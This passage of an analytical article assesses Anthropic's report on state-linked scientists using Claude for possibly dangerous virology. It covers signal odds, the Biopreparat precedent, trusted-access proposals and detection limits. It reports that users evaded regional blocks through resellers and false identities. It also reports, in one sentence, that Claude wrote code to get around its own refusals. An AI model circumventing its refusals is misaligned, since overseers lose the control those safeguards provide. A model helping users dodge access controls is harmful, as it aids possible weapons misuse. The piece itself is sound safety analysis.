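odds of hostile intent after seeing a sign = odds before × r

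Here r is the share of hostile users who show the sign divided by the share of honest users who show it. If both groups are equally likely to ask a question, r is 1, and the question doesn't change the odds that the user is hostile, however well the classifier interprets it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 scientists who ask about a certain virus is hostile. If a user asks a question that all of these scientists would ask, the chance that the user is hostile stays at one in 1,000. A sign that is 20 times as common among hostile users as among honest ones raises that chance to about 2%, so a company that blocked everyone who showed it would block about 50 honest scientists for each hostile one. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 29%.

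On this reasoning, account information can add to what the question reveals, but some of the signs in Anthropic's cases are weaker than they sound. Anyone in an unsupported country has to evade the regional block to use Claude, whatever their purpose. Planning at a military institute to make a virus more harmful is more worrying, though military institutes also study diseases for defensive reasons. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called that combination concerning but said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

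Sometimes the user doesn't know what their work is for either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. A scientist in that position could answer every question about intent truthfully and still be helping to build a weapon.

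Biopreparat also poses a problem for Anthropic's preferred solution. The company argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access, backed by evidence about the user's account and institution and enough retained data to detect misuse. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, agrees that only trusted researchers should have such tools. But a state programme can give its scientists genuine jobs at legitimate laboratories, and they may be sincere when they apply for access.

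The argument for trusted access is that users would have to provide evidence before getting in, whereas with a public model Anthropic has to find each suspicious user and ban them again whenever they return. If Anthropic couldn't check an institution, it could turn it down without having to prove anything about the applicant's motives. That would have made access harder for all five of these users. It would also exclude some honest scientists, especially in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and some of them would presumably use another company's model, as the virologists did.

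Account checks can fail in the same ways that the regional blocks did in these cases, through resellers, false identities and services that keep no records. Approved users could also resell their access.

### How far the cases can be generalised

Anthropic said it was not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm. It took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models and routinely evade its controls, not that Claude poses an imminent threat. Weber, quoted by Volz, went further and described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which the published evidence doesn't establish.

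The evidence is also one company's account of conversations that outsiders can't read. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication, but that doesn't mean they checked the records behind it. Anthropic also benefits if people accept that advanced biology needs trusted access, which it offers. Yet the report includes several facts that make Anthropic look bad, such as that a banned operator came back quickly and that Claude wrote code to get around its own refusals. A company interested only in advertising its safeguards would probably have left those out.

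These cases may not be typical of the people Anthropic is trying to stop. In one search, the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Such a search will find scientists with state connections but miss a lone attacker without them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's main threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled attackers and states. The ChatGPT users fit that description better, but much less is public about them.

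Companies can count only the misuse they detect. Five serious cases would be reassuring if Anthropic caught nearly all of them, but if it caught one in a hundred, there were about 500. Nothing in the report shows which estimate is closer. Any cases Anthropic missed probably differ from the five it found, because careful users leave fewer signs, and Anthropic has no conversation to review when a reseller keeps no records or sends the question to another company's model.
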